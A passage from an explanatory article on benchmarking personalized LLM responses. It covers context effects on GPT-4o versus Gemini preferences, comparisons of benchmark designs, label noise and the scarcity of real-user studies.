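The contexts changed which model people preferred. When neither the models nor the evaluators had a context, people chose Gemini 1.5 Flash over GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, and the rest were ties. When the models and evaluators all had the same context, people chose GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. The human comparison used only 100 questions, so Gemini's lead without context could be due to chance, but LLM judges' preferences shifted in the same direction on the full set.

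Both models' responses were meant to satisfy the context, and evaluators then judged which did so better. This avoids planted differences like those in *Personalized RewardBench*. The table compares the information available to the people and models in three of these projects.

| Project | Author of the context | Writer of the responses | Judge of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Saw the asker's own description | Saw the rubric and was told to follow or avoid it | The instructions fixed the label, and the later LLM judge saw the rubric |
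| Malaviya and colleagues | Saw only the question | Saw the question, and the context in one of three settings | People and LLMs saw the question and responses, and the context in two settings |
| Kirk and colleagues, prompted version | Saw the user's earlier data | Saw the new conversation and the description | The user, who didn't know which version was which |

Malaviya and colleagues test whether models follow stated preferences, not whether they can infer them, because their contexts describe no real person and give the preferences as explicit answers to follow-up questions. GPT-4o chose the answers in each context and was then one of the models tested, which might have given it an advantage. A wrong-user control would mean little because there are no users, but swapping in other plausible answers to the same questions would show how closely each model follows the answers it is given.

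### What a cleaner test costs

A test maker who doesn't deliberately create the difference between two responses has less control over the items' difficulty. Often both responses will satisfy the context, or neither will. In the three comparisons that Malaviya and colleagues ran, the share of ties among human judgments rose from 4–11% without context to 14–20% when everyone had it. Keeping only the clearest pairs would partly make the test artificially easy again, so any rule for discarding pairs should be set in advance.

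Labels also become noisier, because outsiders find it hard to judge a response on someone else's behalf. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports that human judges agreed with each other on only 40% of personalized prompts, but it treats this result as inconclusive because the sample was so small.

Asking the users themselves avoids this problem, but people aren't fully consistent. In *PRISM-X*, the average Kendall's τ between a participant's ratings and rankings of the same four conversations was 0.57, so the two agreed on about 78% of pairs. If both measures are equally noisy and their errors are independent, about 12% of pairwise labels are wrong. With a share e of wrong labels, a model whose true accuracy is a will appear to score

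e + (1 − 2e)a,

provided its mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels. A real gain of 10 points would then show up as about 7.6, and detecting it would take roughly 75% more items.

Studies with real users are also rare. Balepur and colleagues looked at 31 papers on personalization from a major language-processing conference in 2025, and only two had tested their systems with the people meant to use them. Money alone probably doesn't explain this, since *PRISM-X* paid its 530 participants about £5,500 in total, at £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes. Keeping in touch with people long enough to separate the context from the test is harder. Only about a third of the original 1,500 participants returned for *PRISM-X*.
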